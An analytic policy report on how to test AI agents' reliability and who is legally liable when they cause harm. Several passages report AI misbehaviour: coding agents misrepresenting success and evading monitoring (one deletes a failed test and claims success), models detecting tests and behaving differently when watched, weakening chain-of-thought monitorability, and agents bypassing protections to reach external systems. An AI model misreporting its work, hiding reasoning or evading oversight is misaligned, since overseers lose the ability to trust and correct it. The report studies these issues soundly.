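A tester has to infer an agent's failure rate from a limited number of trials. If the true rate is p, the chance that the agent gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. At that confidence level, it takes about 100 trials without a failure to show a rate below 3%, and about 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

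The test is demanding for the company too. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. An agent ten times better would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A regulator could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials for the same confidence.

A company can reduce the number of tests it needs by adding a second safeguard. Suppose an invoice agent pays the wrong account less than once in 100 tries, and a separate program that compares account numbers with the supplier register misses fewer than one wrong account in 100. Together they would let through less than one wrong payment in 10,000. Testing each claim takes only about 300 trials without an error, so 600 tests replace 30,000, although the combined confidence falls to about 90%. This is a strong practical argument for hard limits outside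 the model. The calculation holds only if the program catches the agent's mistakes at least as reliably as it catches other wrong payments, which would not be true if a fraudster changed the supplier register and so fooled both the agent and the program.

### Where independence fails

An agent's steps are rarely independent. An agent that notices a failed command and tries again may have a success rate well above 60% over 50 steps, while one that misreads the customer's name at step 2 may get every later step wrong. The calculation shows how quickly small errors add up, but a company should measure how often the agent completes whole jobs instead of multiplying the success rates of individual steps.

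Repeated trials of one task are not independent either. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running ten such tasks 3,000 times each would produce 30,000 trials but mostly show how the agent performs on those ten. Consistent failures are easier to manage, though, because a company can find them in testing and keep the agent away from those tasks.

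The trials also have to resemble the work the agent will do. Testing it on thirty thousand ordinary invoices shows little about how it handles the rare one in a foreign currency. Attackers make rare failures more frequent, because they look for the cases that fail and repeat them. For prompt injection, a regulator needs skilled people trying to break the agent as well as a count of trials without failures.

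### What current tests show

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1. Four successes in five runs give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04.

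Overall reliability improved only slightly over those two years, even though accuracy rose a lot. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to do the same task.

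Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, but not reliably better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. On the general tasks, some of the newest models were worse at this. This is a problem for any rule that relies on an agent to ask for help when it is unsure.

The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models broke far fewer customer service rules. Most violations were not severe, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, and a regulator should too, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can still have a good average.

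These results are too limited to justify approving an agent for high-stakes work. Even an agent that passed all 26 airline tasks would have shown only that its failure rate on similar tasks was below about 11%. Another AI model judged the rule violations, the tests did not include attacks, and several companies have since released stronger models.

Records of real use avoid some of these problems. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions with programming agents. Around 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and around 2% contained a severe attempt to evade monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Programmers can often recover from such failures, but a company that counted failures from its agents' own reports would have missed this one.

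### Why a good result may not last

Test tasks are tidier than real ones. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that software can check, and METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In its November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

The gap may be very wide. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam compares estimates with measurements of different kinds of work, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a hospital.

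Errors in a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Rabanser and colleagues kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the benchmark they used, because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. When the answer key is wrong, an agent loses marks for answering correctly. If just 1% of a test's tasks have a wrong answer key, an agent that answers every task correctly will score only 99%, so the test can't show that it is 99.9% reliable.

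Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on findings by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise, though a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it normally would. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real data and realistic tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal a test.

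The last problem is that products change. Thirty thousand trials of one version without a failure do not prove that the next version is reliable, because it may run on a different model.

### What developers disclose

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues searched for public information about 30 leading agents as of the end of 2025. Their findings suggest that a buyer or regulator could learn very little about most of them.

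| What the researchers looked for | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 disclosed none |
| Testing by an outside body | No information for 23, documented for 3 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 provided them, and 6 more gave only summaries |
| Monitoring of usage | 12 had none, or only warned users who reached a usage limit |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 documented one, and 4 had none documented |

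Many developers test only the model, not the finished agent. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, four came with safety tests of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. A test of the model alone can't show whether the agent will misuse a payment tool.

The index covers only public information, and some companies may have run tests they haven't published. The researchers gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four companies replied with substantive comments. Some products will have improved in the past year. Even so, the simplest rule for a regulator would be to require providers to publish what they tested, on which version, how many times, and how often the agent failed.

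### Testing in the deployer's own setting

The deployer knows the real work, so it should do some of the testing. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices could run it on 30,000 old ones with the payment tool disconnected, then compare its choices with the payments that proved correct. Software can do the comparison and people need to examine only the differences, which makes a large test affordable when the job has clear right answers.

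A replay of old invoices doesn't include suppliers' responses to the agent, so it cannot show how the agent would deal with a supplier who disputes a payment. The old payments may also include mistakes that nobody noticed. The company should add rare cases, reworded instructions, failed tools and planted attacks to the test, and run the difficult cases several times.

A small clinic could not do all this. Its system provider could supply the test cases and run most of them, leaving the clinic to check its own connections and permissions.

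### Supervised trials and staged release

In a supervised trial, the agent does real work but a person checks the results, ideally before they take effect. The AI Act lets providers run pre-launch tests of high-risk systems in real conditions for up to six months, with one possible extension. One requirement is that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. An agent that sends payments could meet this requirement only if each payment were held until a person had checked it.

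A staged release applies the same idea after launch. The agent starts with a few users or small amounts, and gets more only if its failure rate stays below a limit. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot to full use, with higher minimums where no person reviews the output.

The rule of three gives a minimum size for each stage. Utah's prescription pilot moves to spot checks after 1,250 patients. If each patient had one renewal, 1,250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate was below about 1 in 400. At 10,000 renewals a month, that would still allow about 24 serious errors a month. A regulator should therefore choose the tolerable rate first and calculate the trial's size from it.

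A trial with no reported failures shows only that nobody noticed one. If reviewers catch half the errors, the trial has to be twice as long to support the same claim. Reviewers often catch less than half of agents' errors, so a trial should include planted errors to measure the share they catch.

### Retesting after updates

Companies should retest an agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or permissions change, before it resumes high-stakes work. They can rerun their existing test cases automatically and add new ones so that nobody tunes the agent to a familiar set. Small changes could go through a shorter test, unless they let the agent take a new irreversible action.

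The agent can also become less reliable even when nobody has changed it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because databases move, data formats change and companies update the tools that agents call. Quarterly tests would catch some of these problems. Article 15 of the AI Act provides a legal basis for repeated testing of high-risk systems, since it will require the systems to perform consistently throughout their life and providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A declared accuracy level is of little use if the provider has already replaced the version it describes.

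Urgent security fixes need an exception, or the rule would leave known weaknesses unfixed. The company could install the fix at once and reduce the agent's permissions until the test is done.

### Logs, and what they miss

Logs let a company find failures that its tests missed. A useful log records each action, the result, the permission the agent used, any approval, and the version of the model and instructions. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is rather short for mistakes that surface slowly, such as a wrong entry that an accountant finds at the end of the tax year.

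Whole sequences of logged actions matter more than single entries. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent may take a different path each time it does a task, so a company cannot approve one path and assume that the agent will follow it. An agent that can write code might also build its own way to send email, which the official email tool would not log, so the mail server should keep a log as well.

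Many companies also log the model's written reasoning and use another AI model to check it for signs of trouble. This has been valuable because the reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything.

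That reassurance has weakened within the year. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can work out, from an AI system's actions and other evidence, what it is doing and whether that matches what they wanted. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For example, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up when the reasoning is very long.

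In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect the trend to continue. In their experiments at OpenAI, better basic training improved models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down, while reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they wrote. These abilities are only indirect measures of monitorability, and the results don't show that models are hiding misconduct in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning.

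A regulator should not accept a model's written reasoning as the main evidence of what an agent did or why. Records of the agent's actions are stronger evidence if a separate system keeps them and the agent cannot edit them. These records can show, for example, that an agent sent money to the wrong account, but not what it intended.

### Incident reports with deadlines

Incident reports reveal failures too rare for one company to see. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and each has a serious failure once in ten years, a regulator who collects reports from all of them would hear of about two a week, while most of the companies would see none in a given year.

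Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, providers will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died and two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. An attack can spread through agents in minutes, so critical services also need a way to warn each other immediately.

The duty does not cover most office agents, because they are not high-risk systems. It also leaves out near misses, such as a large wrong payment that a bank happened to stop. Near misses are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so reporting them would give regulators earlier evidence. Companies will hide near misses if each report leads to a fine, so there is good reason to protect those that report promptly.

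Reports should also state how many times the agent acted. Five wrong payments in 1,000 would be alarming, but five in 5 million may be a lower error rate than the company's clerks could achieve.

### Outside audits

An outside auditor can choose test cases the company has not seen, inspect logs, and check whether the version in use is the one the company tested. The EU's code of practice for model providers gives independent evaluators an important role. It also requires tests of models connected to tools, because a model may do more as part of an agent than in a chat. But the code cannot cover every set of permissions that deployers give their agents.

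The difficult part is getting access to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers. That is a legitimate reason to withhold evidence from the public but a poor one to withhold it from a regulator, who should receive the full version in confidence.

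Auditors who test dangerous abilities also need secure facilities. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity work after agents acted against real people during one of its tests, and kept it paused until it had tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### The missing standards

A technical standard could specify how many trials a company must run, which changes require a new test, and what a log must contain. The European standards meant to do this for high-risk systems are late, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy.

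The main international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but the certificate does not show how often a particular agent fails. Staufer and colleagues found security and management certificates much easier to find than safety results, particularly for business products, so buyers could easily mistake a certificate for evidence of safety. NIST's work on agents may eventually produce better tests, but using them will be voluntary.

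Aviation has a more exact requirement. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. No regulator could verify such a figure for an agent by running trials, and aircraft makers don't rely on trials alone either. They also analyse each part, add backups and limit the damage a failure can do. For agents, a financial or medical regulator could set a tolerable rate for each serious error, such as a payment to the wrong person or a dangerous prescription renewal, and leave the standards bodies to specify how companies must show they meet it.

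## Who is responsible when an agent does harm, and is existing law enough?

The company that deploys an agent is usually the easiest party to hold responsible when it does harm, because the company chose the agent's task and permissions and often has a contract with the person affected. New EU rules, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, also let injured people claim from the maker of a defective agent without proving the maker was careless. Existing law therefore covers much of the harm agents can do, but it gives much less protection to people who lose only money, and it cannot make a company pay more than it has.

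### One cancelled repair and four possible defendants

Suppose a company that lets flats in Dublin uses an agent to handle repair requests. A tenant reports that the carbon monoxide alarm beside her boiler keeps going off. The agent decides that the alarm needs a new battery, cancels the gas engineer's visit and closes the request. Two days later, the tenant is in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning.

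Everyone involved contributed to the harm. The model misread the message. The system provider had given the agent a tool that could cancel any visit, with no check for dangerous faults. The letting company had switched off human approval for cancellations because it slowed things down. The clerk who uses the agent had not looked at that day's list of closed requests.

The table shows what the tenant could try, assuming that Ireland has adopted the new EU rules and that the agent went on sale after they took effect.

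| Claim against | Contract | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk (user) | No, because her contract is with the company | Possible, but the employer normally pays for an employee's carelessness | No |
| The letting company (deployer) | Yes, if it broke a duty to keep the boiler safe | Yes, if it set up or supervised the agent carelessly | Usually not, unless it substantially modified the agent |
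| The system provider | No | Possible, if a careful designer would have added a check | Yes, as the manufacturer, if the agent was defective |
| The model provider | No | Possible, but hard to prove | Perhaps, as the maker of a defective component |

The tenant's simplest claim is for breach of contract. A landlord that has promised a safe boiler breaks that promise whether a clerk or an agent cancels the engineer's visit. The letting company could then try to recover the money from the system provider, but software contracts often cap such claims. If the tenant wins €200,000 and the cap is a year's fees of €12,000, the company must still cover the remaining €188,000. Large firms can also write terms in their own favour. JPMorgan, for example, leaves losses from its AI agent with the client, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

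A negligence claim is harder, because the tenant has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. If a human clerk had carelessly cancelled the visit, the employer would have been automatically liable. An agent is not a legal person and cannot be legally careless, so she has to find carelessness in how the company chose, configured or supervised it. UK consumer law treats agents and human employees alike, and the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) extends this to agents that another company built. But that guidance does not change the law of negligence.

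The letting company could use the weakness of human approval in its defence. The tenant would have to show that a person would more likely than not have stopped the cancellation. In Anthropic's trial, people refused only about 14% of dangerous commands, so the company could argue that approval would probably have made no difference and that switching it off did not cause the injury. Yan's study, in which people blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, would support the tenant. A court might well reject such a statistical argument, but a better response is to ask why the company relied on such a weak safeguard.

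### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The directive replaces a 1985 law. A manufacturer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. Covington (2025) explains that the new version covers software and AI and lets people claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. The directive also covers software that runs in the cloud, as most agents do.

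The tenant would still have to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. To make this easier, the directive lets a court order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, once she has a plausible case. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or the link is likely. The provider can then try to rebut the presumption.

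Another presumption applies when a product breaks mandatory safety rules. It will help few people harmed by agents for now, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027 and will not cover most agents even then.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but this does not settle what counts as a defect in a product that everyone expects to make some mistakes. If a court compared error rates, an agent that cancelled fewer urgent visits than the clerks it replaced might pass, and the tenant would lose. If the court looked at the design, the missing check on gas faults could be a defect even if the agent made fewer errors overall. Looking at the design seems better here, because a simple rule that no agent may cancel a gas visit would have prevented the injury at almost no cost.

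The directive's biggest gap is financial loss. ActuIA points out that the seller of a branded agent will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. Someone whose agent pays €5,000 to a fraudster cannot claim under the directive, and neither can an applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects. Companies cannot claim under it at all, so a firm whose agent deletes its business records has to rely mainly on its contract.

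National governments have been slow to implement the directive. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* reports that the first member state adopted it around the start of 2026, and notes that Northern Ireland also has to implement it. By June, about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to use the old national law until parliament acts.

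The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains. Agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules, which do not clearly cover software. However, a major update may bring an agent under the new rules.

### Many hands, and who has the evidence

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this *problem of many hands* in 1980. Gardhouse and colleagues apply it to AI agents, arguing that agents widen the gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers know, and that duties to disclose information do not fix the split in responsibility.

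The Dublin case shows why. The model provider may know how often its model misreads safety messages, but not that this copy can cancel gas engineers' visits. The system provider knows about the cancellation tool, but perhaps not that its customer turned off approval. The letting company knows its own settings but cannot inspect the model. Each can truthfully say somebody else could have prevented the accident, and the tenant has none of their records.

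The directive deals with part of this by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any one of the liable parties, which can then seek contributions from the others. The companies still argue about their shares, but they do so among themselves after the tenant has been paid, and with access to far more evidence than she has. Before that, she still needs to prove her case against one of them.

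Blame can also fall on the wrong person inside a company. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared workers near an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. It describes interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions that AI systems had made. The study is too small to show how common this is. But companies are now naming a human "owner" for each agent, and the clerk in Dublin could easily lose her job over a setting that her manager chose.

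SmarterArticles also reports a proposal from a group at Harvard to classify agents much as medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, and to place liability on whoever actually controls the agent. Control is a sensible basis for liability, but the letting company and the system provider each have part of it, so the proposal would still need a rule for dividing liability between them or making each liable for the full amount.

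### What courts have decided

Courts have ruled on few cases about agents built on general models, so lawyers draw on cases about chatbots, trading programs and cars. The best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges are likely to disagree with it.

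In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The exchange had cancelled the trades as an obvious mistake. The court held that the exchange had no right to do so, because the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, who had not intended to exploit an error. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody writes an agent's individual decisions in advance. A court would therefore have to decide whose knowledge counts when one agent persuades another to accept an absurd deal.

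Two American cases concern companies further up the supply chain. A federal court in California decided in 2024 that Workday, which supplies hiring software, could face a discrimination claim on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot go ahead in 2025, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Neither ruling established that the supplier was liable, and the parties in the Florida case agreed to settle in January 2026. But the rulings suggest that suppliers cannot count on getting such claims dismissed at the start.

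Juries can also divide responsibility. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned 67% of the blame for a fatal crash to a driver who had been using Tesla's Autopilot and 33% to Tesla. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity gives more support for holding the user responsible, because the court treated a shopping agent as the user's tool. But that ruling was about access to a computer, so it doesn't establish that users are liable whenever their agents cause harm.

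### What insurers cover and exclude

A judgment against a small company is worth little without insurance. Older business policies often don't mention AI, so they may cover an accident involving an agent simply because it caused an injury. Insurers call this "silent" cover, and some are trying to end it.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. One of them covers bodily injury. If a US landlord's policy included that clause, it might not pay for a poisoned tenant. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Because these clauses are optional, a company has to read its own policy to know what it covers.

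Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for AI that performs worse than expected. It might cover a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Somebody has to measure the system's performance before such a policy starts. AIUC, a US start-up, combines insurance for agents with a technical standard and an audit. If these products succeed, insurers will have a commercial reason to demand the tests that most developers do not publish.

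Insurers worry most that many customers could claim at once. They can pay for a $10 million accident at one company, but 10,000 such accidents from one faulty model would cost $100 billion. Compulsory insurance would not solve this by itself, because insurers might refuse to offer it or might cap payouts at a low amount.

### What the UK's regulators say

The UK's official position is that existing law applies to agents. The CMA, the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (30 October 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. The ICO had already said that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance.

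On 16 November, the regulators published a joint letter to ministers about their work and what they expect from firms that launch personal agents (DRCF, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) highlights the regulators' complaint that some companies had not always talked to them early or openly. He also criticises the government for not publishing a position on agents that use public services. For instance, if a personal agent enters the wrong income in a benefits claim, the claimant needs to know whether the office will treat it as an honest mistake, and rules about shopping will not settle that.

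The ICO has gone furthest in asking what agents do in practice. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO made enquiries of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute after agents bypassed protections and reached external systems. Neely (2026) rightly stresses in *AI agents* that these are enquiries, and that the ICO has not found any of the four in breach.

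The ICO also published a 37-page call for evidence on 8 October, with responses due by 20 November. According to *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026), the document gives the ICO's current reading of the law on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. For each theme, it sets out the difficulty, what the ICO expects and what the ICO still wants to know. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

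One question is who counts as the *controller*, the party that decides why and how to use personal data and so carries most of the legal duties. A letting company that gives an AI agent its tenants' messages is clearly a controller. The system provider may become one too if it uses those messages to improve its product. It is much less obvious who the controller is when a personal agent decides for itself which companies to contact.

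The ICO admits that current training practices make it hard for model developers to comply with data protection law, and it is raising this with the government. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, gives the example of someone who wants their details removed from a model already trained on them. An engineer can delete a record from a database, but a trained model has no single record to delete. More guidance will not make that request easy to carry out, so either the technology or the law has to change.

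### The best case for rules written for agents

Compensation cannot restore a life or undo the exposure of someone's medical history. The threat of having to pay it also gives a company too little reason to be careful if the harm could far exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a start-up has €2 million, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its agent will cause €1 billion of damage. The expected damage is €1 million a year, but the start-up can expect to pay at most €2,000 of it. The start-up would therefore lose money by spending €100,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent far more damage than it cost.

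Small losses also often go uncompensated. If an agent overcharges 100,000 customers by €20 each, the losses total €2 million, but hardly anyone will sue over €20. A regulator or a group claim can help only if somebody notices the pattern.

Courts are also slow. The case against Workday began in February 2023, but the court did not let it proceed as a nationwide group claim for age discrimination until May 2025. By the time a court decides whether an agent was defective, its provider may have replaced the model several times. A rule that applies before launch can prevent harm while courts are still deciding who is liable.

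The gap in Europe is partly political. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including some outside product liability, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules. One Green member compared a harmful AI system to an exploding phone charger, saying nobody would excuse the charger as innovative.

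These arguments strongly support limiting what agents may do to a power grid and requiring logs that an injured person can obtain. They do not show that the law needs a separate category for agents, and the EU AI Act does not have one.

### The best case for existing law with guidance

Existing law applies, and covers harms that nobody listed in advance. A judge does not need a definition of an agent to decide that a landlord broke a promise or a shop misled a customer. Guidance is also quick to issue and revise.

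A separate law for AI agents could make things worse if companies treated it as covering all their duties. A letting company might follow every rule in that law and then argue that it had no further duty to the tenant. General duties are harder to satisfy on paper because they depend on what was reasonable in the circumstances.

Companies can learn from guidance what regulators think, but it leaves the hard questions to courts. Neely similarly concedes that, although companies can name someone accountable for every agent now, clear answers to the difficult cases will take longer. Guidance cannot make a company liable for an agent's carelessness as it would be for an employee's, or extend the Product Liability Directive to lost money. Small amendments to existing law could fill both gaps without a new code for agents.

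### The best case for waiting

Rules written today may regulate the wrong thing. A law written in 2023 would probably have regulated chatbots' answers, but the largest risks now come from agents' tools and permissions. No court has yet ruled on agents under the Product Liability Directive, so lawmakers do not know which gaps in the law will matter most.

Compliance also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. If legal advice, testing and paperwork cost €50,000, that is 25% of revenue for a firm that earns €200,000 and 0.01% for one that earns €500 million. TechRound, a news site for start-ups, argues that the UK's approach creates uncertainty for young companies without specialist lawyers, and more friction than they would meet in the United States. This objection applies to vague guidance as much as to new law, because a short, precise rule can cost a small firm less than a general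 duty that only a lawyer can interpret.

Rules that delay useful agents also have victims, such as the patients in Utah who would miss doses while they waited for an appointment.

But if lawmakers wait without requiring companies to report failures, they could know little more in three years than they do today. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for detailed technical rules and weak for requiring incident reports and logs, since those records would show whether the technical rules are needed.

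### What regulation has done to deployment

There is very little direct evidence on how rules affect the use of agents. One clear example is Utah, where ordinary state law barred Doctronic's agent until a temporary waiver allowed it. The growing use of agents in China provides almost no evidence about the effect of the national policy, which came out only in May 2026, near the end of the period surveyed.

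Older technologies provide better data. Janssen and colleagues studied apps in Google's store before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018, and found that the law led about a third of apps to leave the store and roughly halved the number of new ones. This large effect suggests that compliance costs can be substantial. The study does not show that people were worse off overall, because it does not put a value on privacy, and some of the missing apps may have depended on careless use of data.

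The closest parallel to a model provider is a company that supplies materials for medical implants. Patients sued DuPont in the late 1980s and early 1990s over jaw implants made by another company, each of which contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on lawyers, and then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that suppliers' increased legal risk led to a large fall in new inventions in implants. In 1998, the US Congress protected suppliers that were not themselves at fault.

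If every accident with an agent led to a claim against the model provider, providers might refuse to serve hospitals or charge them much more. The comparison with DuPont is limited, because surgeons decided how to use its material, while a model chooses an agent's actions. A model provider that hides a known fault has no good claim to protection, but it has a much better one if it disclosed the fault to a system provider that then let the agent cancel gas engineers anyway.
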